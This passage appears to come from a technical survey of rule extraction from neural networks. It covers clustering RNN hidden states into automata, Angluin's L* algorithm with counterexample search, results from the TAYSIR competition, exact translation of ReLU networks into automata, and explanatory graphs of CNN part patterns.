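Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Run the network on many sequences and record every hidden state.
2. Divide the recorded states into groups.
3. For each group and symbol, count which group the next hidden state falls into, and keep the most common one.
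4. Mark a group as accepting if the network accepts at its centre.
5. Merge equivalent groups, meaning groups that give the same answer for every possible continuation.

Suppose step 2 gives three groups for the network above: A holds only the starting value, B holds the other positive values, and C holds the negative values.

| Group | Next group after a 0 | Next group after a 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
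| A | B | C | Yes |
| B | B | C | Yes |
| C | C | B | No |

A and B are both accepting and have the same transitions, so they merge. The result is the "even" and "odd" automaton from the first section, with 1 in place of a and 0 in place of b.

With only one group, the automaton would accept everything or nothing and match the network on about half of all sequences. Having too many groups does less harm than having too few, because step 5 can merge the extra ones. But if every recorded hidden state had its own group, the automaton would reproduce the recorded sequences but lack transitions for most new ones.

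### Grid cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units this gives q^N cells, or 6,561 for eight units and three intervals. Their algorithm explores only the cells that the network reaches. It tries strings in order of length, creates a state whenever the network enters a new cell, and stops following a branch when it returns to a cell already visited. It computes each cell's transitions from the first hidden state that reached the cell, not from a majority of the hidden states in it.

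Different values of q can give different automata. Omlin and Giles look for the smallest q whose automaton is consistent with the training strings. This favours accuracy over fidelity when the two conflict, as they did in the experiments.

Omlin and Giles trained 25 eight-unit networks on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. The networks misclassified 0.8% of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.6% of strings of 100 symbols. Omlin and Giles attribute the extra errors to hidden states that become less stable as strings get longer, which does not happen in an automaton.

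### Clusters instead of cells

Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, use k-means, which places k centres among the recorded states and assigns each state to the nearest one. The number of clusters no longer grows with the number of hidden units. A variant, k-means-x, adds features for the sequence a state came from and its position in that sequence, so states close together in time tend to share a cluster.

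They compared four types of network with different numbers of gates, which control how much of the old hidden state a network keeps. One task was to pick out 0110 from all sequences of four symbols. The other was to detect three zeros in a row in sequences of 5 to 20 symbols. The table gives the number of clusters needed with ordinary k-means, averaged over five networks.

| Network | Gates | 0110: clusters for 100% accuracy | Three zeros: clusters for 70% accuracy |
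|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | 0 | 11.0 | 72.2 |
| MGU | 1 | 6.0 | 13.6 |
| GRU | 2 | 11.2 | 159.4 |
| LSTM | 3 | 14.6 | 31.8 |

The GRU's figure for the second task is too low, because three of its five networks never reached 70% with up to 200 clusters, and Hou and Zhou counted each as needing 201. They conclude that a network should have gates, but as few as possible.

A four-state automaton solves the second task perfectly, so needing 13.6 clusters to reach 70% accuracy is a poor result even for the best network. One reason is that k-means groups hidden states by distance, whereas the states of an automaton differ in how they respond to later symbols. Hou and Zhou also leave out the merging step, so every cluster remains a separate state.

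They then trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They tried between 2 and 20 clusters, and 2 worked best. This may be because reviews contain thousands of different words, and more clusters leave fewer recorded transitions for each pair of cluster and word. The two-state automata are easy to read. In some, words such as "wonderful" and "spectacular" lead from the rejecting state to the accepting one, and in others "dullest" and "boring" lead from the accepting state to the rejecting one.

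The automata agreed with the one-gate networks on only 74.9% of reviews, or 77.8% with k-means-x. Hou and Zhou built and tested the automata on the same 200 reviews, so agreement on new reviews could be lower. An automaton with two states cannot track the balance of praise and criticism, so one "boring" can move it from accepting to rejecting, however many compliments came before.

### Which networks give reliable automata

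The Tomita grammars are seven simple rules for strings of zeros and ones, such as "no three zeros in a row" (grammar 4) and "an even number of zeros and an even number of ones" (grammar 5). Researchers know the smallest automaton for each, so they can check whether an extracted automaton is exactly right.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained ten second-order networks on each grammar and extracted an automaton for every number of clusters from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of the 130 automata per grammar classified every test string correctly, ranging from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1.

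For most grammars, accuracy was poor and variable with fewer than eight clusters. If one cluster contains two different states, the same symbol can lead from it to two different clusters, and the majority rule keeps only the more common transition. Beyond a certain number, extra clusters mostly contain outliers, which the merging step removes.

For grammar 4, one network classified all the short test strings correctly after 40 passes through the data, but under 1% of random 200-symbol strings. The automaton extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly, so its fidelity to the network on those strings was also under 1%. The heading above the accuracy figures calls them errors, but the discussion treats them as accuracies.

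The type of network also affects whether the extracted automaton is correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata from five types, all trained to 100% accuracy on their training strings. For grammars 5 and 6, only second-order networks and a similar type that also multiplies inputs by hidden units gave correct automata. Grammar 5 is hard because it rejects any accepted string once a single symbol is changed. The researchers suggest that distance, which k-means relies on, may not separate the hidden states of LSTMs and GRUs.

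They again stopped at 15 clusters, which may have been too few. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted an exact automaton for grammar 5 from a GRU by a different method. It had 316 states before merging and four afterwards. With a coarser division of the hidden states, the same method gave 115 states after merging and 96% accuracy. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, also report faithful automata for all seven grammars, using a method that builds on state merging from research on learning grammars. (The next section covers methods that learn an automaton by putting questions to the network.)

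### Turning a game policy into a small machine

Koul and colleagues mainly wanted to explain recurrent policies for Atari games. They train two small networks called quantised bottlenecks, one for the hidden states and one for the features the policy extracts from the screen. Each compresses a vector into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, then reconstructs the vector from them. They then insert both networks into the policy and, if its score drops, train the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities.

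The new policy can have only finitely many hidden states. Koul and colleagues run it, record the transitions and merge equivalent states to get a Moore machine, an automaton in which every state has an output, here an action. The table shows the results with 64 bottleneck units for the hidden state and 100 for the screen.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before → after merging | Distinct observations after merging |
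|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 → 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 → 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 → 8 | 29 |

The losses in the last two games came from rare situations that the bottlenecks reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press "fire" after clearing the first board, and the machine never pressed it.

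The machines show some facts that are hard to see by watching the game. The Freeway and Bowling machines have only one observation, so they ignore the screen. The Freeway machine always moves up, and the Bowling machine plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop. In Pong, each observation leads to the same next state whatever the current state is, so the machine needs no memory. But the observations are unnamed codes, and Koul and colleagues did not work out what they mean.

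### What the states mean

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging states makes the machines harder to understand, because it combines logically equivalent states even if the screens that lead to them look completely different to a person. They therefore start from the unmerged machine and shorten it in ways that keep its structure, for example by drawing a long chain of states without branches as a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the screen.

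In Pong, the shortened diagram had one decision point, which the policy reached once per round. The screens that led to different branches were almost identical, and they differed because the ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds.

To test whether such decisions matter, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time and kept each change if the score did not fall. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, including 102 in one Space Invaders machine. The resulting policies play a fixed sequence of actions. They compare the original policies to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes based on whether the temperature is odd or even.

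Koul and colleagues' Pong policy seems to react to the screen without using memory, while Danesh and colleagues' can play without seeing the screen. The policies came from separate training runs, but both descriptions could fit a single policy. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same screens, and a policy could choose its next action from either the screen or the number of steps played. Danesh and colleagues' test, like Ringer and Tokic's pruning of trees, also preserves the score rather than fidelity to the original network. That network did respond to the ball's position, although doing so didn't improve its play.

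Results were different in tasks with random variation. In pole balancing, pruning left two decision points, and the machine switched between pushing left and right mainly according to the pole's velocity. In spacecraft landing, one machine still had 184 of its 195 decision points after pruning, too many to summarise. In randomised Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states.

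### Kolen's objection

Kolen's 1994 paper *Fool's Gold* argued that an extracted automaton can be an illusion, for two reasons. First, a group of nearby hidden states may not behave like a single state. Two automaton states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs. Kolen ran a three-unit network from 1,000 starting points within 0.01 of each other. After seven steps some points gave different outputs, and after 50 they had spread throughout the region the network can reach. Using smaller groups only delays this spread. As a result, the extracted automaton seems to move between states at random, although the network is deterministic.

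The second reason is that the result depends on how the observer divides the hidden states. Kolen's example is a point moving steadily around a circle. An observer notes at regular intervals whether the point is on the left or the right, which gives runs of r's followed by runs of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. The sequences from points with many different speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because checking it requires comparing two counts of any size. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same motion produces a language that requires an even more powerful kind of grammar.

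Casey's theorem answers the first point for networks that perform a finite-state computation. Kolen's network did not, and nobody knows in advance whether a network trained on film reviews does. Wang and colleagues reply by citing their 2017 experiments, in which the choice among ten random initial hidden states per grammar made little difference once there were enough clusters. But they trained a separate network from each initial state, so this mainly shows that training is reliable. Nearby hidden states could still drift apart on long strings, where some of their networks failed badly.

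Koul and colleagues avoid the problem by making the network finite, but its Breakout score shows that the finite network is different from the original. Kolen accepts that none of this matters if the designer uses the network only to design an automaton and then discards the network.

### Transducers in 2026

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) uses networks in this way. A transducer is an automaton that also writes output as it reads, for example turning "run" and a tag for the third person singular into "runs". Transducers run efficiently on phones, but an expert needs about 40 hours to write one for a language's basic inflections.

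Their method changes the network to make clustering easier. They train it to predict the output at every symbol, because training it only to accept or reject strings did not separate the hidden states well on real data. They also penalise the spectral norm of the weights, the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector. A small norm keeps nearby hidden states close together instead of letting them spread apart as Kolen described. But if the penalty were so strong that every update shrank all differences between states, the network would gradually lose what it had read earlier, as the even-ones network with weights of ±0.9 does.

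Ginn and colleagues also address two weaknesses of clustering. They run the network on invented strings as well as real ones, so that fewer transitions are missing. If a symbol often leads from one cluster to several different clusters, they split the original cluster instead of keeping only the most common transition.

Across the 22 languages compared on inflection, the extracted transducers produced the correct word form 76% of the time on average, against 90% for handwritten ones. They matched the handwritten transducers for Cebuano and Tajik but did much worse for Tagalog, at 38% against 78%. OSTIA, a standard algorithm that learns transducers directly from examples, did better than the extracted transducers only for Swahili. The extraction method was less effective at predicting pronunciation and modernising old spellings. One likely reason is that the network processes letters from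 left to right, while the correct output can depend on letters it has not yet reached.

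## Automata learned by putting questions to the network

Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* groups sequences by how the teacher classifies their continuations, rather than clustering hidden states by distance. It treats the teacher as a black box and uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the teacher accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton, the hypothesis, agrees with the teacher on every sequence. If it doesn't, L* needs a counterexample, a sequence on which the two disagree.

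### The observation table

L* records the answers in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending. A cell is 1 if the teacher accepts the beginning followed by the ending, and 0 if not. For example, the two-state language from the first section contains the sequences of a's and b's with an even number of a's. Its table starts with one row in the upper part, for the empty sequence ε, and one column, also for ε. The lower part has a row for each one-symbol extension, a and b.

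The table is closed if every lower row equals some upper row. Here the row for a is 0 and the only upper row is 1, so L* moves a to the upper part and adds its extensions, aa and ab.

| Part | Beginning | Ending ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 1 |
| Upper | a | 0 |
| Lower | b | 1 |
| Lower | aa | 1 |
| Lower | ab | 0 |

The table is now closed, and each distinct upper row becomes a state. The row for ε becomes the accepting state "even", and the row for a becomes "odd". Reading an a in "odd" leads to the row for aa, which equals the row for ε, so the automaton returns to "even". The other transitions are found the same way. The hypothesis is correct after five membership queries.

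L* learns every two-state language correctly at the first attempt, because one state accepts, the other rejects, and a single symbol leads from the start state to the other. A language that needs more states may require a counterexample. Suppose the teacher accepts sequences without two a's in a row. It accepts ε, a and b, so the first table is closed with one state, and the hypothesis accepts everything. The sequence aa is a counterexample. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) describes a version of L* that adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table.

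The rows for ε and a are both 1 at this point, but adding an a to each gives a, which the teacher accepts, and aa, which it rejects. The table is inconsistent because two equal rows have unequal extensions, so L* adds the ending a, which separates them.

| Part | Beginning | Ending ε | Ending a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 1 | 1 |
| Upper | a | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | aa | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | b | 1 | 1 |
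| Lower | ab | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | aaa | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | aab | 0 | 0 |

The three distinct upper rows give the correct three-state automaton. If some finite automaton matches the teacher exactly and all the answers are right, L* always ends with the smallest such automaton. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the number of steps is polynomial. Unlike k-means, L* does not require anyone to choose the number of states in advance.

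### Why equivalence queries are hard

Running the network once answers a membership query, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many sequences. With 28 symbols, there are about 300 trillion sequences of length ten alone.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that two deterministic automata can be compared in polynomial time. A program can run both in parallel and list the pairs of states they reach together. The automata differ only if, in some pair, one state accepts and the other rejects. Two ten-state automata have at most 100 pairs, but a network has too many possible hidden states to list in this way.

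Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that, for some networks, no general procedure can decide whether a network is equivalent to a given automaton. These are recurrent ReLU networks that assign a probability to each sequence and compute with unlimited precision. Such a network can simulate any computer program. The proof turns a program into a network that gives a sequence of n a's the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, exactly as a certain one-state automaton does, unless the program stops. A general test for equivalence would therefore determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. If the comparison covers only sequences up to a given length, equivalence can be decided, but this takes exponential time in the worst case.

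Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered networks whose probabilities over all sequences add up to 1, with any computable activation function. For these, an algorithm can always determine whether the network and the automaton give some sequence probabilities that differ by more than c. It checks sequences one by one until the unchecked ones have a total probability below c under each model. If the sequences are limited in length, the problem is NP-hard. The proof uses a network with two hidden units whose output does not depend on which symbols it reads. All the difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow several paths at once, so the proof does not cover the deterministic automata that L* produces.

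Real networks have limited precision, so in principle they are finite automata. But a network with 50 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ hidden states. Practical methods therefore replace the equivalence query with a search for counterexamples, which may miss some.

### Searching for counterexamples in the hidden states

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) build a second automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into groups, and run it alongside L*'s hypothesis. If two sequences lead to the same group but to different states of the hypothesis, the two automata conflict. Because the hypothesis has no redundant states, some ending must be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. The grouped automaton gives the same answer both times, so at least one automaton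 is wrong. The method runs the network on both sequences followed by that ending. If the hypothesis is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. Otherwise the method splits the group and compares the automata again.

In the even-ones network from the previous section, all hidden states start in one group, but the hypothesis assigns ε to "even" and the sequence 1 to "odd". The empty ending distinguishes "even" from "odd". The network accepts ε and rejects 1, as the hypothesis predicts, so the grouping is wrong and the method splits the group, separating the hidden values 1 and −0.964.

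In practice the first split is coarse and can create about a thousand groups, while each later split adds only one. The method checks every counterexample against the network, so none are false. But the two automata can agree with each other and both be wrong. In one experiment the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs. From GRUs with hidden size 100, it extracted the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds. In 54 further experiments on random languages, it recovered the exact language 36 times. From nine GRUs trained on ten-state languages, it extracted eight automata with 10 or 11 states and one with 155. These automata matched their networks on at least 99.8% of sequences on average, including sequences of 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles's grid, even with only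 two intervals per unit, did not produce a complete automaton for these networks in 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had over 60,000 states.

Weiss and colleagues next trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses among letters, reaching 100% accuracy on about 44,600 sequences. They then ran L* for up to 400 seconds, using either their own search or random sampling.

| Network | Search | Agreement with network | Deepest nesting handled |
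|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random | 94.19% | 3 |

L* typically learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. For the GRU, the hidden-state search found ten counterexamples, each within 11 seconds. Random sampling found two, the second after 32.6 seconds. The ninth counterexample from the hidden-state search was a sequence with unbalanced parentheses that the network wrongly accepted despite its perfect training score.

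An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was also perfect on its 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences. The search found within seconds that the network accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. However, the extraction failed as a translation, because the last complete automaton had 134 states and its accuracy on the training sequences was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can represent this network. The method worked much better here for testing the network than for explaining it, and the mistakes could be recognised only because people already know what an email address looks like.

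### Random tests and their guarantee

Random sampling found few counterexamples in those experiments, but it needs no access to the hidden states and comes with a statistical guarantee. Angluin had proposed it as a substitute for the equivalence query, and Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the number of tests for the i-th hypothesis as

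n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

The algorithm accepts a hypothesis if it agrees with the network on all n(i) random inputs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis needs 100 × (2.996 + 0.693) ≈ 369 tests, and the tenth needs 993.

As in Boix-Adserà's calculation for distillation, a hypothesis with an error above ε passes n random tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With n(i) tests in round i, this is less than δ/2ⁱ. The chance of ever accepting such a hypothesis is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ. Each round adds another chance of a mistake, so later hypotheses need more tests to keep the total within δ.

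The guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the tests are drawn. If the tests are random strings over the email task's 38-character alphabet, only about one in a million ends like one of the training addresses, in .com, .net or a code such as .co.uk. A one-state automaton that rejects every string would almost certainly pass 369 such tests, even against a network that recognised addresses perfectly.

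The formula also does not guarantee that the algorithm finishes. If no finite automaton matches the network, the tests can keep producing counterexamples, and the automaton keeps growing. Someone then has to stop the run, and the guarantee does not cover the resulting automaton, because it has not passed its tests.

### What happened in the TAYSIR competition

The 2023 TAYSIR competition tested these methods on a common set of networks. More than 40 teams registered and seven submitted surrogates (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). The first track had 11 networks that accept or reject sequences. The winning team (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023, *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*) and another team (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023, *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*) both used L* or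 a closely related algorithm, but searched for counterexamples in different ways. The table shows how often their surrogates disagreed with the networks, with the number of states in brackets where the teams reported it.

| Task | Training data | Muškardin and colleagues | Mayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial | 7.5% (7,708) | 8.4% (about 38,400) |
| 2–5, 7 | Artificial | 0% (2 to 9) | 0% (2 to 10) |
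| 6 | Artificial | 0.002% (18) | 0.001% (2) |
| 8 | Enzymes | 32.7% | 32.7% (1) |
| 9 | Nested grammar | 0.7% | 3.1% (about 33,700) |
| 10 | Nested grammar | 1.5% | 5.2% (about 18,300) |
| 11 | Enzymes | 0.8% | 2.2% (about 16,000) |

On Task 6, an automaton passed its test but still missed some of the network's behaviour. Mayr and colleagues tested their two-state automaton on random sequences of 22 symbols, and it passed. Muškardin and colleagues easily learned an automaton with 18 states, and stronger tests then produced many more counterexamples and a much larger automaton. They suspect that the network had learned a simple language imperfectly. On the competition's test set, however, the two-state automaton was slightly more faithful than the one with 18 states, because the extra states describe what the network does with sequences that hardly ever occur in that set.

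Task 1 suggests that L* can also overfit to a network's mistakes. The network labelled 99.8% of its test sequences correctly, and the true labels came from a language that some finite automaton recognises exactly. So that automaton would disagree with the network on about 0.2% of similar sequences, while the extracted automata had thousands of states and disagreed on more than 7%. L* treats every answer from the network as exact, so each isolated error can force it to add states.

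For task 8, Mayr and colleagues' results got worse the longer they ran the extraction. They eventually submitted an automaton that rejects every sequence, which agreed with the network 67.3% of the time. Muškardin and colleagues scored almost the same and also found no structure in the network. For task 11, by contrast, the best surrogate matched the network on 99.2% of sequences, but the network itself was right on only 59.8%.

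The organisers' baseline clustered hidden states with k-means, and was wrong about half the time on the first six tasks. This comparison is unfair to clustering, because the organisers had removed the networks that their baseline could imitate perfectly. The scoring combined disagreement with the network, memory use and running time, but did not measure readability. The software needed about 120 MB even for an empty model. TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN* page now offers the networks and datasets as an archive, so newer methods can use the same tasks.

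### Networks that output probabilities

Many recurrent networks predict the next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a sequence. The TAYSIR manual explains that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these predicted probabilities, including the one for the end of the sequence. A weighted automaton, which has a weight on every transition, can imitate such a network. The weight it gives a sequence is the sum of the weights of all the paths that read it.

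Eyraud and colleagues give an example with two states. It always starts in the first state and can stop only in the second, with probability 1/4. In the first state, an a leaves it there with weight 1/2 or moves it to the second with weight 1/6. A b then leads to the second state with weight 1/3 from the first, or 1/4 from the second. (It can also lead back to the first, where the automaton cannot stop.) The probability of ab is therefore

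(1/2 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 1/4) × 1/4 = 5/96, or about 5.2%.

Spectral methods find such an automaton from a table much like L*'s, called a Hankel matrix, H. The cell for a beginning p and an ending s contains the network's probability for ps. If a weighted automaton with r states produced these numbers, then H = P·S, where row p of P holds the weights of the r states after reading p, and column s of S holds the weight of finishing with s from each state. For each symbol σ, another table, H_σ, contains the probabilities for pσs and equals P·E_σ·S, where E_σ holds the transition weights for σ. The method factors H approximately into P and S, then solves for each E_σ. L* merges beginnings whose rows are equal, while the spectral method also uses rows that are weighted sums of other rows.

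Query-based methods adapt the L* algorithm. Weiss and colleagues later extended their approach to deterministic automata with probabilities by relaxing the definition of equivalence. In TAYSIR's second track, Muškardin and colleagues sorted the outputs a network gave on known sequences, divided them into 10 to 200 intervals, and replaced each output with its interval's average, so that L* could treat the intervals as ordinary outputs.

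TAYSIR measured the mean squared error between the probabilities that the network and the surrogate assigned to a sequence. The table gives the two teams' errors on four of the ten tasks as a percentage of the spectral baseline's error, with the number of states in brackets.

| Training data | Muškardin and colleagues | Mayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial (task 1) | 27% (866) | 66% (14) |
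| Artificial (task 2) | 0.4% (131) | 2.8% (32) |
| Software | 4.7% (162) | 2.1% (4) |
| Natural language | 72% (1,412) | 92% (218) |

Query-based methods did better than the spectral baseline, but only slightly on natural language. More states did not always help. On the software task, an automaton with four states did better than one with 162.

Squared error is a poor guide to fidelity here because most sequences have tiny probabilities. If 20 symbols are equally likely, a sequence of 100 has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, so a surrogate that outputs 0 for every such sequence has almost no error. On one set of biological sequences with 20 symbols, an automaton with five states had an error of zero to the precision reported, but this may be due more to the tiny probabilities than to the automaton's fidelity. Comparing the automaton's predictions for each next symbol with the network's would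 be more informative.

Both ordinary and weighted automata can be hard to read. In *Explaining recurrent neural networks using rule extraction*, van der Wart (2020) extracted both kinds from a network that detects botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. The automata had good fidelity, but van der Wart judged them too complex, in size or in meaning, to explain the network's overall behaviour easily. The states of a weighted automaton are hard to interpret because the automaton can be partly in several at once, and because the spectral method can produce negative weights.

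### Nesting and large alphabets

No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses of every depth. An automaton with k states must reach the same state after two different numbers of opening parentheses between 0 and k. If the same closing parentheses then follow, it accepts or rejects both sequences, although at most one of them can be balanced. This is why L* kept adding levels in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues. The resulting automata were faithful on the training sequences but did not contain the general rule.

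One solution is to learn a richer type of model. VPL*, an earlier method for recurrent networks, learns visibly pushdown grammars, which can describe nesting of any depth. It records badly nested sequences as rejected without testing the network on them. da Silva and Yovine test the network on these sequences too. They also replace VPL*'s search through hidden states with random tests, so the method works for other architectures, including transformers. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, VPL*'s approach gave an automaton with two states. When badly nested sequences were also tested, the automaton had 53 states, because the network accepted some of them. The two-state automaton was accurate for well-nested input but did not show the network's mistakes on badly nested input.

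Large alphabets cause a different problem, because L*'s table needs at least 1 + nk rows for n states and k symbols. For Mayr and colleagues' two-state automata over 64 symbols, the minimum is 129 rows, exactly the number of membership queries they report. For ten states and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it is 100,001 rows, and every new ending requires another query for each row.

Numerical inputs first have to be converted to symbols, which adds a source of error. In PeerJ's *Review History* (2021), a reviewer of a paper that applied L* to images of handwritten digits pointed out that a counterexample might result only from too coarse a conversion, rather than from an error in the automaton. Without a way to tell these causes apart, it is hard to know whether the automaton is right.

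### Exact translation of feedforward networks

An automaton that reads the digits of numbers can also represent a network with no recurrence. *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) writes a ReLU network's inputs and outputs in binary, one above the other, and builds an automaton that reads them column by column. The automaton accepts exactly when the network would compute those outputs from those inputs. This method requires no queries and leaves no approximation error.

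Addition shows how the construction works. To check that 01 + 01 = 10 in binary, the automaton reads the left-hand column, which contains 0, 0 and the result 1. This can be right only if the next column carries a 1, so the automaton moves to a state that requires a carry. The next column contains 1, 1 and the result 0, which produces a carry, so the automaton returns to its first state and accepts. Similar automata handle the ReLU function and multiplication by a fixed weight. Sälzer and colleagues combine them into one automaton for each unit, then for each layer, and then for the whole network. Real numbers can have infinitely many digits, so the full construction uses automata that read infinite sequences.

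The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the total length of the network's weights and biases. Sälzer and colleagues show that this is unavoidable unless P = NP. Deciding whether a network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, but deciding whether an automaton accepts anything takes time proportional to its number of states. If small automata could always be built quickly, checking a network for forbidden outputs would be quick too.

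*On Challenges and Opportunities in the Translation of Deep Neural Networks* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2023) describes a prototype that translates binarised networks, whose weights and biases are all 1 or −1, into automata. The test networks had one input, one output and one to five layers of two units. Even at this size, running time and the number of states grew exponentially with the number of layers. For networks with four layers, merging equivalent states during construction removed over 80% of the states, so much of the growth came from the method of construction. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange conclude that a practical version would have to build the automaton more directly. The automaton would be useful mainly for verification, because its rules are about binary digits and carries, which are even further from the meaning of the inputs than the network's weights are.

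## Graphs of parts and concepts drawn from image networks

Decision trees are poorly suited to photographs. An axis-aligned split might test whether the pixel in row 80, column 120 is brighter than 0.5. That pixel might show a bird's beak in one photograph and the sky in another where the bird is slightly further left. A soft tree that takes pixels as input has the same weakness, because each of its weights is tied to a fixed position.

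Researchers who want readable nodes therefore start from features inside the network. Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), whose layers contain small grids of weights, also called filters. The network slides each filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The results form an activation map, or feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Ras and colleagues write one layer as

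A′ = maxpool(ReLU(A ∗ K + b)),

where A is the layer's input, K the filter, b the bias and ∗ the sliding weighted sum. In a single row of pixels, the filter (−1, 1) responds to a step from dark to bright. It turns 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0. If the step moves one pixel to the right, the peak moves with it but stays just as high. Filters in later layers read the maps of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger patterns, such as a head.

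### The explanatory graph

A single filter often responds to several things, such as the head and neck of a horse, or a texture in the background. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) separate these responses without labelled parts. Each node in their graph is a part pattern, one of the things a filter responds to. Each edge connects a pattern to one in a higher layer that becomes active in the same images at a stable relative position.

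The method assumes that the parts of an object appear together and keep roughly the same arrangement from image to image. If a peak in an activation map comes from a horse's ear, other filters should respond to the face, in about the same position relative to the ear each time. A peak caused by a patch of grass has no such regular neighbours.

The algorithm fits the graph one layer at a time, from the top down. Let μ_V be the usual position of node V, and let V′ be a node in the layer above that appears at position p_V′ in the current image. V should then appear near

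μ_V − μ_V′ + p_V′.

If the ear is usually 10 pixels to the right of the face and 30 pixels above it, then when the face appears at (100, 80), the ear should be near (110, 110). Each node has 15 links to the layer above, and the algorithm combines their predictions into a bell-shaped curve. It multiplies the activation at each position by the height of the curve there and places the node where the product is highest. Training alternates between matching nodes to activations and adjusting the nodes' usual positions and links. The algorithm assigns activations that fit no node to an extra "none" component.

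The resulting graphs are large. For a 50-layer network, the published settings give 15,360 nodes, 5,120 in each of three layers, and about 150,000 links. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) points out that tens of thousands of nodes can stand for tens of millions of neural units. A graph of this size is still too large for anyone to read. The paper's drawing of one shows only 1% of the nodes and 10% of their edges. A reader can look only at the nodes active in a particular image.

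### Stable parts are not the same as fidelity

To test whether a node always marks the same part, Zhang and colleagues measured its distance from the animal's head, back and tail in different images. They divided each distance by the image's diagonal, then averaged the standard deviations of the three distances, so a lower figure means a more stable node.

| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes |
|---|---|---|
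| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 |

These figures cover the 500 highest-scoring nodes, each on its 20 best images. The comparison also favours the graph, because the algorithm uses a node's usual position to place it, while a raw filter's position is wherever it activates most strongly. The images were cropped to the animal, so a node that always marked the same area of the frame would also look fairly stable.

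The second test was to find animals' heads in new images, given three labelled heads per category. A further model links the unnamed nodes to the word "head", according to *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the method. The table gives the normalised distance between the predicted and true positions.

| Images | Explanatory graph | Best of nine other methods | Earlier method with part labels |
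|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200-2011) | 0.086 | 0.233 | 0.092 |
| Six animals (Pascal VOC) | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.177 |
| Thirty animals (ImageNet) | 0.125 | 0.184 | 0.134 |

The last column shows results for an earlier method from the same line of work, which used part labels to choose its patterns. It did almost as well as the explanatory graph, so the graph's main advantage over it is needing fewer labels.

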